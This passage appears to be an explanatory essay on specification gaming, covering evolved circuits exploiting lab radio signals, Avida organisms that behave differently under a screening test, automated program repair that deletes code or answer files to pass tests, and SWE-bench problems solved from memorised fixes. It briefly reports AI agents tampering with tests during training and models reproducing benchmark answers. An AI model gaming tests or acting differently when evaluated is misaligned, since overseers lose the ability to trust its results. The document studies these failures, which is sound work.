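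Out of 20 runs, 10 produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency, but nobody could establish exactly how they worked. When Layzell replaced the transistors with others of the same type, the frequency changed by up to 30%. A simulation that included all the expected stray capacitance did not oscillate.

Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their outputs were weak and changed frequency rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The test board's copper tracks acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that this kind of receiver needs. When someone put a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

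Both parts of the score helped the amplifiers. They earned points for signal strength before any circuit could oscillate. The frequency term was meant to favour true oscillators later, but the equipment took only 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough for that long. Layzell had foreseen that a circuit might pick up an outside signal and had excluded the one source he thought of. A longer test would have exposed only the circuits that picked up fluctuating signals. Testing a circuit inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves would have shown directly whether it generated its own signal.

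Some circuits in Layzell's earlier experiments depended on the laboratory in a different way. They stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with, because they needed the small current that flowed through it to earth. Bird and Layzell confirmed this with a simulation, in which the circuit worked once a resistor replaced the oscilloscope.

In another case, some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a nearby soldering iron from the mains. When Layzell loaded such a circuit again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, and failed only if the board's switches closed in a different order than they had originally. The circuit seems to have needed a particular starting condition, such as a charge left somewhere by the switching sequence. Disconnecting the iron probably sent a tiny disturbance through the power supply that stopped the oscillation, which could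 not restart by itself.

### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a new sense in this way. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with several small platinum electrodes in it. When current flows between electrodes, threads of iron grow along its path. They conduct better than the solution, so they attract more current, and threads that carry none dissolve. Pask rewarded the device by increasing its limited supply of current, which allowed more growth, but he did not specify what should grow.

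Thread growth also responds to vibration, temperature, magnetism and the chemistry of the solution. In about half a day, Pask trained a dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He also grew structures that detected magnetism and acidity.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not do this in practice, because the programmer has to decide in advance which influences can reach the device. If the simulation leaves out radio waves, it will never produce a radio. With real hardware, the designers cannot list every influence that a circuit might use. Simulators also have unplanned effects, such as the one that let robots climb walls in NERO, but those come from errors in the code and don't correspond to anything outside it.

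### An antenna that met its specification

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in March 2006, carried an antenna evolved to meet a written specification. A team at NASA's Ames Research Center, including Gregory Hornby and Jason Lohn, evolved instructions for bending and branching a wire. A standard program calculated how each shape would radiate. The specification gave the frequencies for sending and receiving, the minimum signal strength at different angles and the space available, and the team could score each design on all of these.

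The resulting antenna looked like a badly bent paper clip. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the antenna had to cover different angles, so the team changed how designs were scored and had a new design in about a month. They built and measured the new antenna, and it flew on the mission.

The antenna evolved in simulation, so it could easily have failed when built. Gordon and Bentley describe circuits that John Koza and colleagues evolved in a standard circuit simulator but could not build. The simulator allowed extremely high currents and assumed a temperature of exactly 27 °C. The antenna had a better chance because engineers can accurately calculate the radiation from a bent wire, and because the program scored the properties the mission needed. The team could also measure those properties on the finished antenna, so its strange shape did not matter.

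### Scoring under many conditions at once

In his original paper, Thompson proposed a remedy for circuits that had become too specialised. He would test each circuit on about ten chips from different production batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and base its score on all the results. The tests could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer. The idea resembles Jakobi's use of varied simulations against the reality gap, except that Thompson's variation was physical.

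Thompson built a smaller version, which he described in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). He started from the final population of the tone experiment and continued evolution on five chips, held at the extremes of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. These conditions included temperature, supply voltage, the chip's packaging, the surrounding electronics and the circuit's position on the chip. Gordon and Bentley report that some robustness evolved in four of five cases.

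*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), by Thompson and Layzell, describes a further experiment, which Silva and Floriano (2009) summarise in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*. Each circuit was tested on four chips under different conditions and scored by its worst result, which is stricter than scoring by the average. Suppose one circuit scores 1.0 on three chips and 0.2 on the fourth, while another scores 0.75 on all four. Averaging favours the first circuit by 0.8 to 0.75, even though it nearly fails on one chip. Scoring by the worst result favours the second by 0.75 to 0.2. Thompson and Layzell also penalised unwanted jumps in the output.

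The evolved circuit worked on every chip and under every condition tested. It produced no unwanted jumps in 24 hours and still worked at −50 °C. Its one weakness was that it took several input cycles, instead of half a cycle, to respond to a change of tone. It also worked in a purely digital simulation, so it no longer depended on unknown properties of the silicon.

The varied conditions may not fully explain the circuit's robustness. In the 2000 experiment Thompson and Layzell also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which the evolving circuits could use or ignore, and the final circuit used it. The clock's crystal keeps nearly the same time in heat and cold, so it gave the circuit a reliable time reference that the original one lacked. Selection under varied conditions probably favoured circuits that used the clock, because timing based on stray effects would have failed on at least one chip.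 But without the clock, the same scoring might have produced a much less robust circuit.

Varying the tests does not always lead to general solutions. Gordon and Bentley describe experiments by Miller and Thomson, who tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers and scored it on only some of the 64 possible inputs. The evolved circuits could not multiply in general, even when each generation was tested on a new random selection of inputs. A circuit that works at both ends of a temperature range will often work in the middle, because its components change gradually with temperature, but a correct answer for one pair of numbers is little evidence that a circuit will multiply the next pair correctly.

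Engineers can also evolve several circuits for different conditions instead of one robust design. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a plan to cover a wide temperature range this way, with each circuit handling a small part of it. A simple logic gate evolved at 27 °C gave increasingly wrong outputs as it was heated to 180 °C, and engineers then evolved a new gate for 180 °C. The drawback is that the system has to switch to the right circuit as the temperature changes.

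### The revival of bitstream evolution

Thompson's method depended on a chip whose maker, Xilinx, had published what every configuration bit did. Xilinx discontinued that series shortly afterwards, and manufacturers began to encrypt their bitstreams and keep the formats secret. Work of this kind largely stopped until hobbyists and researchers reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used that chip to evolve circuits without a clock once more.

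One of their tasks was to evolve an oscillator with a set frequency. A small computer counted how often the output rose past 2 volts in one second, and the score was 1 divided by the difference between this count and the target. In the run they report, the best circuit reached the maximum score within 100 generations, but on the oscilloscope its output was mostly high with dips at irregular intervals. In later measurements the count was off by as much as 100 per second. The score depended only on the number of pulses in a single second, so they did not have to be evenly spaced. Layzell's score, by contrast, had included a term for steadiness.

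They then loaded the evolved circuit onto three other chips of the same model. On two it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. After they refrigerated the chip, the circuit didn't start working until the chip had warmed up. The popular claim about Thompson's circuit fits this circuit much better.

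The chips themselves differed little. Whitley and colleagues also designed a simple oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four of them, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They evolved their circuits on one chip at a time and did not use Thompson's remedy. Loading a bitstream took about 3.5 seconds, and they list the difficulty of testing several chips in parallel among their main obstacles.

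## Organisms that evolve to pass a screening test

Thompson and his successors used tests to find circuits they wanted to keep. A test can also remove unwanted variants, such as weeds in a field or infections in a patient. Selection then favours whatever passes the test, including variants that still have the unwanted property but do not show it while being tested. The clearest experimental case comes from Avida, a system for studying evolution inside a computer.

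### How Avida works

An Avida organism is a short program that copies itself. It runs on its own virtual processor, and its copies take up space that other organisms could use. Copying sometimes introduces mutations. Organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, so replication rate serves as a fitness score, and the researchers do not choose the parents.

Organisms can raise that rate by doing calculations. The system supplies them with numbers and gives a faster processor to any organism that outputs the correct result of certain logical operations. Ofria and Wilke describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded eight simple operations and a difficult one that takes at least 19 commands. The difficult operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved in another 50 populations, where it was the only operation rewarded.

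Organisms also evolved to exploit these rewards. Avida originally supplied 16-bit numbers, and organisms soon evolved to guess the answers because guessing often took less time than calculating. The developers switched to 32-bit numbers, which raised the number of possible answers from about 65,000 to about 4.3 billion.

### Ofria's screen

Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, met a harder problem when he studied how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Under such conditions, an organism can succeed by copying itself quickly, but also by becoming robust, so that a typical mutation does less damage to its offspring. Suppose one organism makes ten offspring in a given time, but mutations leave only two of them able to copy themselves. A slower organism that makes six offspring, five of which can copy themselves, leaves more working descendants.

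Ofria and Wilke describe how their group demonstrated this effect in work published in 2001. The group let each of 40 strains evolve for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at a high one. The strains evolved at the high rate usually copied themselves more slowly. The group then took the pairs in which the strain evolved at the low rate was clearly faster and made the two compete. In every pair, the slower strain won once the mutation rate was high enough.

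Ofria wanted to study robustness on its own, so he tried to stop organisms from evolving to replicate faster. The system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Ofria expected this limit to keep replication rates from rising.

The rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria traced the rise to the test, which gave every mutant the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. In the main population, where the numbers varied, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had. Discover (2005), a science magazine whose reporter interviewed Ofria, says instead that the organisms stopped processing the numbers. Either behaviour would pass the test, because the test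 removed only mutants that were faster than their parents. Ofria could not remove every mutant that seemed dead, because he needed harmful mutations in the population to study robustness against them.

Behaviour that changes under test, which researchers also look for in AI models, does not require any understanding of the test. Suppose a mutation lets an organism do a rewarded operation, but only when the first number it receives is odd. If the test always begins with an even number, this organism shows no gain during the test and survives, while a mutant that can do the operation on any numbers shows a gain and dies. The screen therefore favours any mutation whose advantage happens to depend on inputs that are absent from the test.

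Ofria then gave the test inputs the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms now performed the rewarded operations only some of the time, probably by making them depend on the random inputs. An organism that performed an operation half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed, it returned to the main population, where the operation sped up its replication.

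The fix that worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent in the main population. The system removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. There was no longer a separate test environment whose inputs could act as a cue, and an organism that avoided removal once could still be removed later.

Both published accounts are anecdotes based on what Ofria told others, and neither gives replication rates or the number of runs. In Discover he says he cannot stop the organisms from adapting, so he may have found the final fix after 2005. His explanation is still well supported, because when he changed the test inputs, the organisms that survived the screen changed too.

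### One test against an advantage that compounds

The random behaviour succeeded because each mutant faced the test once, while faster copying gave an advantage in every generation. A simple calculation that ignores any later screening illustrates the difference.

Suppose a mutation can double an organism's replication speed, and the organism uses this advantage a fraction *p* of the time. It passes the test with probability 1 − *p*. After that, its line grows by an average factor of 1 + *p* per generation relative to its rivals. After *n* generations, its expected number of descendants, divided by a rival's, is

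(1 − *p*) × (1 + *p*)^*n*

An organism that uses the advantage half the time has a 0.5 chance of passing and then grows 1.5-fold per generation. After ten generations, its expected number of descendants is 0.5 × 1.5^10, or about 29, times that of a rival. That figure averages the half of these mutants that die in the test with the half that survive and end up with about 58 times as many descendants as a rival.

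| Share of time the advantage is used | Chance of passing | Growth per generation | Expected share after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 29 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 71 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Over ten generations the best value of *p* is about 82%, and it moves closer to 100% with more generations. A single screen can therefore favour organisms that use a forbidden advantage most of the time. Most of these mutants fail, but the descendants of the few that pass take over.

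Testing each mutant several times helps less than one might expect. Six independent tests cut the chance of passing at *p* = 50% to 1 in 64, which slightly more than cancels ten generations of growth. But an organism that uses the advantage only 10% of the time still has a 53% chance of passing all six tests, and its expected share after ten generations is about 1.4. More generally, some small value of *p* gives a net advantage whenever the number of generations exceeds the number of tests.

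Ofria's system did screen later generations to some extent, because every new mutation triggered another test. Let *u* be the share of offspring with a new mutation. At *p* = 50%, half of these fail, so the growth factor becomes 1.5 × (1 − *u*/2), which stays above 1 as long as fewer than two thirds of the offspring are mutants. With an average of one random mutation per offspring, about 63% are mutants, and the growth factor is only 1.03. For a variant that uses the advantage 30% of the time, it is 1.05. Frequent mutation makes the screen much stronger, but in this simplified model both variants still spread.

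Tracking in the main population changes the calculation. If the system removes an organism whenever it uses the advantage, the survivors are those that did not use it, so they gain nothing from it. The growth factor is then 1 − *p* per generation, which is below 1 for any organism with a chance of using the advantage.

### Networks that learned the order of the items

A regular pattern in a test can also let a variant score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Lehman and colleagues describe such a case from the work of Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, who were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it knew when it learns something new. They evolved networks whose connections could change during their lifetime, and presented each network with objects such as apples and mushrooms, rewarding it for eating food and punishing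 it for eating poison. In every generation, the researchers randomly changed which objects were edible so that the networks could not evolve with the answers built in.

Some of the best networks had almost no connections. They ignored most of their sensory input, including what they would have needed to tell food from poison. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by basing each choice on the reverse of its most recent reward, which made it eat one item, leave the next and so on.

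Ellefsen and his colleagues solved the problem by presenting the items in random order, so that a network that simply alternates is right only about half the time. They had already randomised which objects were edible but, as can happen with Jakobi's simulations, had not thought to vary the feature that the networks had evolved to rely on. A held-out test with the items in a different order would have shown that these networks were only alternating.

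### Barnyard grass that resembles rice

Ofria and Ellefsen could change the test and run evolution again to find out what selection was favouring. Biologists who study weeds or parasites usually have to infer this from populations that have already changed.

Barnyard grass is one of the worst weeds in rice paddies, and some populations of it look very much like rice. When a weed evolves to resemble a crop, biologists call it Vavilovian mimicry. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist quoted in Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, explains that rice farmers in Asia traditionally weeded by hand and could easily find and remove any weed that stuck out. A weed that looked like rice was more likely to pass this visual screening and produce seed for the next generation.

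Olsen and researchers in China compared rice-like and ordinary populations of barnyard grass from the Yangtze River basin and sequenced their genomes. The rice-like plants resemble rice seedlings because they have a small tiller angle, meaning their side shoots grow nearly upright. Their lines separated from the ordinary ones as recently as about 1,000 years ago and passed through a genetic bottleneck, a period when only a few plants left descendants. The genome regions that showed signs of selection contained 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape, including *LAZY1*, a key gene for tiller angle.

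This is strong evidence that selection changed the plant's shape, but the evidence that weeding caused the change is less direct. Genomes can show that some variants spread faster than chance would explain, but not why. Upright shoots might also help a weed reach the light in a dense stand of rice. The date doesn't identify the cause either, since people had been fighting this weed for several millennia, according to Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019).

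Hand weeding remains the most natural explanation, because it accounts for why the weed resembles the crop around it and why the resemblance appears in seedlings. Fan Longjiang of Zhejiang University describes the process as unintentional selection similar to domestication. A more direct test would be to grow both forms in weeded and unweeded paddies and count how many plants of each form produce seed. If the rice-like form did better only in the weeded paddies, weeding would have to be the source of its advantage.

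### Malaria parasites that rapid tests miss

Rapid tests let health workers diagnose malaria where they cannot examine blood under a microscope. In Africa, most of the tests for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes much of the continent's malaria, detect a protein called HRP2. The antibodies in the test also react to a similar protein, HRP3. A parasite that has lost the genes for both proteins can still make people ill, but the test comes out negative. If health workers treat only patients who test positive, this parasite is more likely to survive and spread to other people.

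*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* reports a survey of 12,572 people along the country's borders with Eritrea, Sudan and South Sudan. The researchers compared rapid tests with more sensitive methods that detect the parasite's DNA and proteins. They estimated that tests for HRP2 would miss 9.7% (95% confidence interval 8.5% to 11.1%) of *falciparum* cases because the parasites lacked the HRP2 gene.

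The researchers also examined where the chromosomes had broken. Deletions of the HRP3 gene had different patterns, which suggests that they arose several times independently, but one HRP2 deletion had recently spread through all the regions sampled. The researchers propose that the HRP3 deletions came first and that testing and treatment then strongly favoured the loss of HRP2. This order makes sense because a parasite without HRP2 can still trigger the test if it produces HRP3, so losing HRP2 is most useful to a parasite that has already lost HRP3.

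Blood samples analyzed in *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* show that parasites with both deletions were already circulating in Ethiopia that year, and that HRP3 deletions were common. Ethiopia had introduced rapid tests after revising its guidelines in 2004, but they were not yet widely used, and the World Health Organization adopted its test-and-treat policy only in 2010. Something other than mass testing must therefore explain why so many parasites had already lost HRP3.

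Testing could still be the reason the HRP2 deletion later spread, since mutations arise before selection acts on them, in parasites as in a genetic algorithm. The recent expansion of a single deletion would be expected if it gave parasites a strong advantage. But the same pattern could appear if the deletion arose in a strain that was spreading for another reason, such as drug resistance. The survey also sampled each place over a limited period and did not compare regions that relied on HRP2 tests with regions that did not. Test-and-treat is a plausible selective pressure with a clear mechanism, but the population data do not isolate its effect.

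Switching tests could provide better evidence. Some rapid tests detect other proteins, such as lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that the parasite uses to get energy from sugar. If HRP2 testing drives the spread, parasites without HRP2 should lose their advantage where health services switch to these tests, but keep spreading in comparable areas that don't switch. The parasite also probably needs lactate dehydrogenase more than HRP2, so a test for this enzyme should be harder to escape by losing a gene.

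## Programs repaired until their tests pass, 2009 to 2026

Programmers catch mistakes by running a test suite after every change. The suite is a set of inputs, each paired with the output a correct program should give. In automated program repair, a search program makes many small changes to a faulty program, uses the test suite to score each version, and continues from the best ones until one passes every test. Researchers call this generate-and-validate repair.

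A patch, or program change, is plausible if it passes every available test. It is correct if it fixes the fault for all inputs and breaks nothing else. A plausible but incorrect patch overfits, meaning it fits the tests but not the behaviour they were meant to represent.

### How GenProg searches for a patch

Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest, Claire Le Goues and colleagues introduced GenProg, the best-known system of this kind, in 2009. It applies a genetic algorithm to patches. The user supplies the source code, at least one test that fails because of the fault, and some passing tests for behaviour that the patch should preserve. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, describes the steps.

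GenProg first selects where to edit, a step called fault localisation. It records which statements run during each test and considers only those that run in a failing test. It treats statements that run only in failing tests as the most likely to contain the fault.

It then edits the suspect code by deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the same program, and never writes a new statement. The idea is that programs are repetitive, so a programmer who forgot a check in one place has probably written it correctly in another.

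GenProg scores each patched program by a weighted count of the tests it passes, and it stops searching when a patch passes every test or time runs out. Evolved patches tend to collect useless edits, so GenProg finally removes every edit that the patch does not need to pass the tests.

GenProg assumes that a patch is correct if it passes all the tests, as *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) points out. No later step checks the patch against anything else.

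### A deletion that passes every test

Suppose a shop's program calculates the price of an order and subtracts £10 if the customer enters a voucher. The programmer forgot to check whether the voucher has expired, and the fourth test below exposes the mistake.

| Order | Voucher | Correct price | Original program | Subtraction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | none | £30 | £30 | £30 |
| £50 | none | £50 | £50 | £50 |
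| £80 | none | £80 | £80 | £80 |
| £50 | expired | £50 | £40 | £50 |
| £50 (not in the test suite) | valid | £40 | £40 | £50 |

The subtraction is the most likely cause of the failure, because only the failing test runs it. If GenProg deletes it, all four tests pass, but the shop no longer accepts any vouchers, including the valid ones that the original program handled correctly.

If each test that passed originally counts 1 and the failing one counts 10, the original program scores 3 and the patched one 13. A correct repair, which checks the date before subtracting, also scores 13. GenProg can build that repair only if the program already contains a suitable date check, but it can always delete code. The score also doesn't guide the search towards the correct repair in stages, because a partial repair still scores 3.

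### Three exploits in program repair

Lehman and colleagues, including Forrest and Weimer, report three cases in which evolved programs scored well in unwanted ways. In the first, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. The tests did not check the intended limit, that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. Checking the length of the list would have caught this patch, but not a patch that returned the right number of zeros.

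In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores although they were clearly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave that program and others in the population perfect scores because the files were missing. The researchers had assumed that a program could not alter its own test, but they had done nothing to prevent it. Lenat had made much the same assumption about Eurisko's list of discoverers. AI agents have since tampered with tests during training.

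In the third case, the programs slept forever to stay under a cap on processor time. The cap was meant to make every program finish within a reasonable time, which a cap on elapsed time would have enforced. A program that never finishes should not pass many tests, and the published account doesn't explain how these programs scored well.

In all three cases the researchers solved the problem by changing the score or forbidding the behaviour. These exploits were easy to recognise once someone looked at the programs, but a patch that removes one seldom-used feature from a large program is much harder to spot.

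### The re-examination of 2015

In 2012 Le Goues, Forrest, Weimer and a colleague reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 faults in real C programs, for about $8 each. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues applied the patches and compared the programs' outputs with the correct ones. They did the same for two related systems: RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order.

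| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches repaired only two of the 105 faults. In 36 of the 105 cases, the developers had deliberately changed what the program did, so there was no real fault to repair.

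Most of the patches gave wrong output even on the test inputs, although GenProg is supposed to accept a patch only if it passes every test. Qi and colleagues blamed what they call weak proxies, tests that check something easier than correct output. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, a library for image files, 73 checked only the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program ended normally. GenProg produced 155 patches for libtiff, 137 of which gave wrong output on the test inputs.

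The error for PHP, a programming language, was less obvious. The script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg's test program ran it with the patched version of PHP, so a patch could change a test's result by interfering with the script. If the patched PHP crashed, the part of the result that the test program checked was zero, which the program counted as success. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible.

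Qi and colleagues then examined the plausible patches, and for every incorrect one they had a test that exposed the error. Most of the plausible patches, like the voucher patch, removed or disabled a faulty feature that only one test used. Some had an extra line or two that made them look more complicated, but their effect was the same as deleting one piece of code or returning early from a function.

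Several of the deletions were dangerous. One version of libtiff contained a faulty check for numbers too large to store. The tests included a case where the check fired wrongly but none where it was needed, so the patches removed it. This reopened a known security hole through which a remote attacker could run code on the machine. Other patches disabled standard functions, such as storing integers in a PHP array, or stopped a program from releasing memory it no longer needed.

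### Stronger tests and Kali

Qi and colleagues also checked whether GenProg would have produced correct patches with better tests. They repaired the test programs, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again with the same random seeds. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, for two of the faults. After they added tests that exposed those too, GenProg produced no patches.

They conclude that stronger tests do not help GenProg produce correct patches. The stronger tests rejected its wrong patches, and its search found no correct ones. The tests were still useful, because a user who gets no patch is better off than one who gets a wrong patch and trusts it.

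One explanation is that GenProg could not express most of the correct patches. SPR, a newer system that can also make changes GenProg can't, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, and GenProg could express only three of those 20. The score also gave the search little guidance. For most of the faults, the unpatched program failed only one test, so the score couldn't show which patches were nearly right. RSRepair's random search reportedly found patches faster than GenProg's evolutionary search did.

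Since so many patches amounted to deletions, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only delete functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or removes a statement. It tries these changes on the 500 most suspicious statements, which gives fewer than 1,700 candidates per fault. It usually finds a plausible patch within an hour if there is one. Kali found plausible patches for 27 faults and correct patches for three, while GenProg had found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for two.

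*A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) uses one of Kali's correct patches, a repair to the PHP function `substr_compare`, as its example of a code-removal patch. Deletion can be the right repair, and in two of Kali's three correct cases the developers had also simply deleted a condition. Qi and colleagues suggest using Kali's patches to locate faults, because the patches often changed the same line or function that the developers later changed. They do not recommend Kali as a repair tool.

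The comparison of plausible patches is somewhat unfair to GenProg because its search stops at the first patch it accepts. The faulty test programs often made it stop too early, whereas Kali used the corrected ones. GenProg might have found more plausible patches if it had continued. But rerunning it with better tests produced no more correct patches, so early stopping probably doesn't explain why it repaired only two faults. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that deletions would pass less often on programs whose tests cover more of their features.

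Experiments on Java programs gave similar results. *ARJA* (2017) cites a study in which GenProg, Kali and Nopol together produced plausible patches for 47 faults. Manual inspection confirmed correct repairs for nine of them.

### Held-out tests on student programs

Smith and colleagues measured overfitting directly with held-out tests. They needed many faulty programs that each had two thorough test suites, so they used homework from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. The homework gave them 998 faulty versions of six small programs that did tasks such as finding the median of three numbers.

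The instructor wrote one test suite from the assignment's requirements. The researchers produced the other mostly by running KLEE, a tool that works out inputs to reach every branch of a program, on the instructor's solution. They gave GenProg the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests, along with all of those tests or a random subset, and ran it 20 times on each combination of program and tests. It found at least one patch for 466 programs.

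By definition, each of these patches passed all the tests used to select it. The median patch passed 75.0% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. For RSRepair, which the study calls TrpAutoRepair, its earlier name, the median was also 75.0% and the mean was 72.1%. Patching was riskiest for programs that already passed most tests, because the tools were as likely to break a held-out test in these programs as to fix one.

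One patch for the median program shows how such an error arises. The student's version returned no answer when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Here GenProg used the six KLEE tests to select patches. The first number is larger than the second in only one of those tests, with inputs 2, 0 and 1, and the third number is the median there. GenProg produced a program that mostly returned the third number whenever the first was larger than the second. It passed all six tests, but it returns 8 instead of 6 for inputs 6, 2 and 8. The patched program failed two of the instructor's seven tests, one more than the student's version.

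Smith and colleagues also tried two simple remedies for overfitting. The first was to minimise each patch. Minimised and unminimised patches did equally well on held-out tests, although earlier GenProg research had claimed that minimising reduces overfitting because a small change has less room for special cases. The second was to combine three or more patches for the same fault by majority vote on each output. As with Feldt's brake programs, the gain was small, and for GenProg it was not statistically significant because the patches were too similar.

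When GenProg selected patches using more of the instructor's tests, the patches did better on the held-out tests, because each extra test could rule out a wrong patch. But even patches selected on the complete suite often overfitted. The instructor's versions of these programs were at most 24 lines long, so the percentages may not apply to large software.

### The response of GenProg's authors

Qi and colleagues thank Weimer for commenting on a draft of their paper, and report that the developers of the GenProg benchmark knew about the faulty test programs and were correcting them. By the time the paper was submitted, a crash of the patched PHP no longer counted as a pass, but the patched PHP still ran the tests and the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code.

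Le Goues, who helped create GenProg, also co-wrote the study by Smith and colleagues that measured its overfitting. Smith and colleagues accept that earlier evaluations were flawed because patches were judged by the same tests used to select them. They also defend the approach in two ways.

One defence of the repair tools is that people overfit too. The students could submit their homework repeatedly and see how many of the instructor's tests it passed, but not which ones. Their final versions also failed some of the held-out tests, and the difference between the students and the tools was not statistically significant. This is a modest standard, since the students were beginners.

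The other defence of relying on tests is that, for most software, a test suite is the specification available. Some repair systems use contracts, formal statements in the code of what each part must do, which can rule out wrong patches more reliably than a few examples can. But few existing programs have contracts. In March 2014, only 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in the Debian software collection used the most popular Python library for them.

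*Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, by Motwani, Soto, Le Goues and colleagues, later examined the same problem in a larger evaluation of GenProg and three other systems on real Java programs.

### Repair by language models

Qi and colleagues expected progress to come from better search and from information beyond the tests. SPR, with its wider choice of changes, found a correct patch first for 12 of the 105 faults. Its successor, Prophet, learned what good patches tend to look like from a large collection of human patches, and raised the number to 14. Language models go much further in the same direction. They have learned from huge amounts of code, can write statements that appear nowhere in the program, and can read a description of the fault.

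Researchers have often used SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, to measure how well language models repair code. Each problem comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch that passes two sets of tests it doesn't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes both before and after the developers' fix, and is included to catch patches that break existing features.

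Hiding the tests prevents the direct overfitting seen in GenProg, which could try patch after patch against the tests used to evaluate them. An incorrect patch can still pass by luck if the tests are weak, and a correct one may fail because the hidden tests check a detail the model was not given.

In 2024, OpenAI had tried to remove unfair problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were selected to form SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500 problems that its language model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

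The audit found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct patch did not need. For example, the tests for one problem in the tool Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, so a patch that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One set of tests covered three issues in a mathematics library, but the model received the text of only one. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

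So a correct patch could fail on at least 82 of the 500 problems, about 16%. A model without inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Models could learn the fixes from their training data, because the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI found that all three models it probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some problems. Its model GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not clearly specified in the description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter around that version. The unfair test therefore favoured models that had memorised the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting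 scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. A researcher made the final decision on the agents' findings and judged 200 problems broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

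Many of the defects again made correct patches fail, but this audit also counted tests that let incomplete patches pass. This was the main defect in 9.4% of all 731 problems according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents' review. These figures are shares of problems, so they don't measure how many of the patches that passed were wrong, since a good model may write a complete patch even when the tests would accept less.

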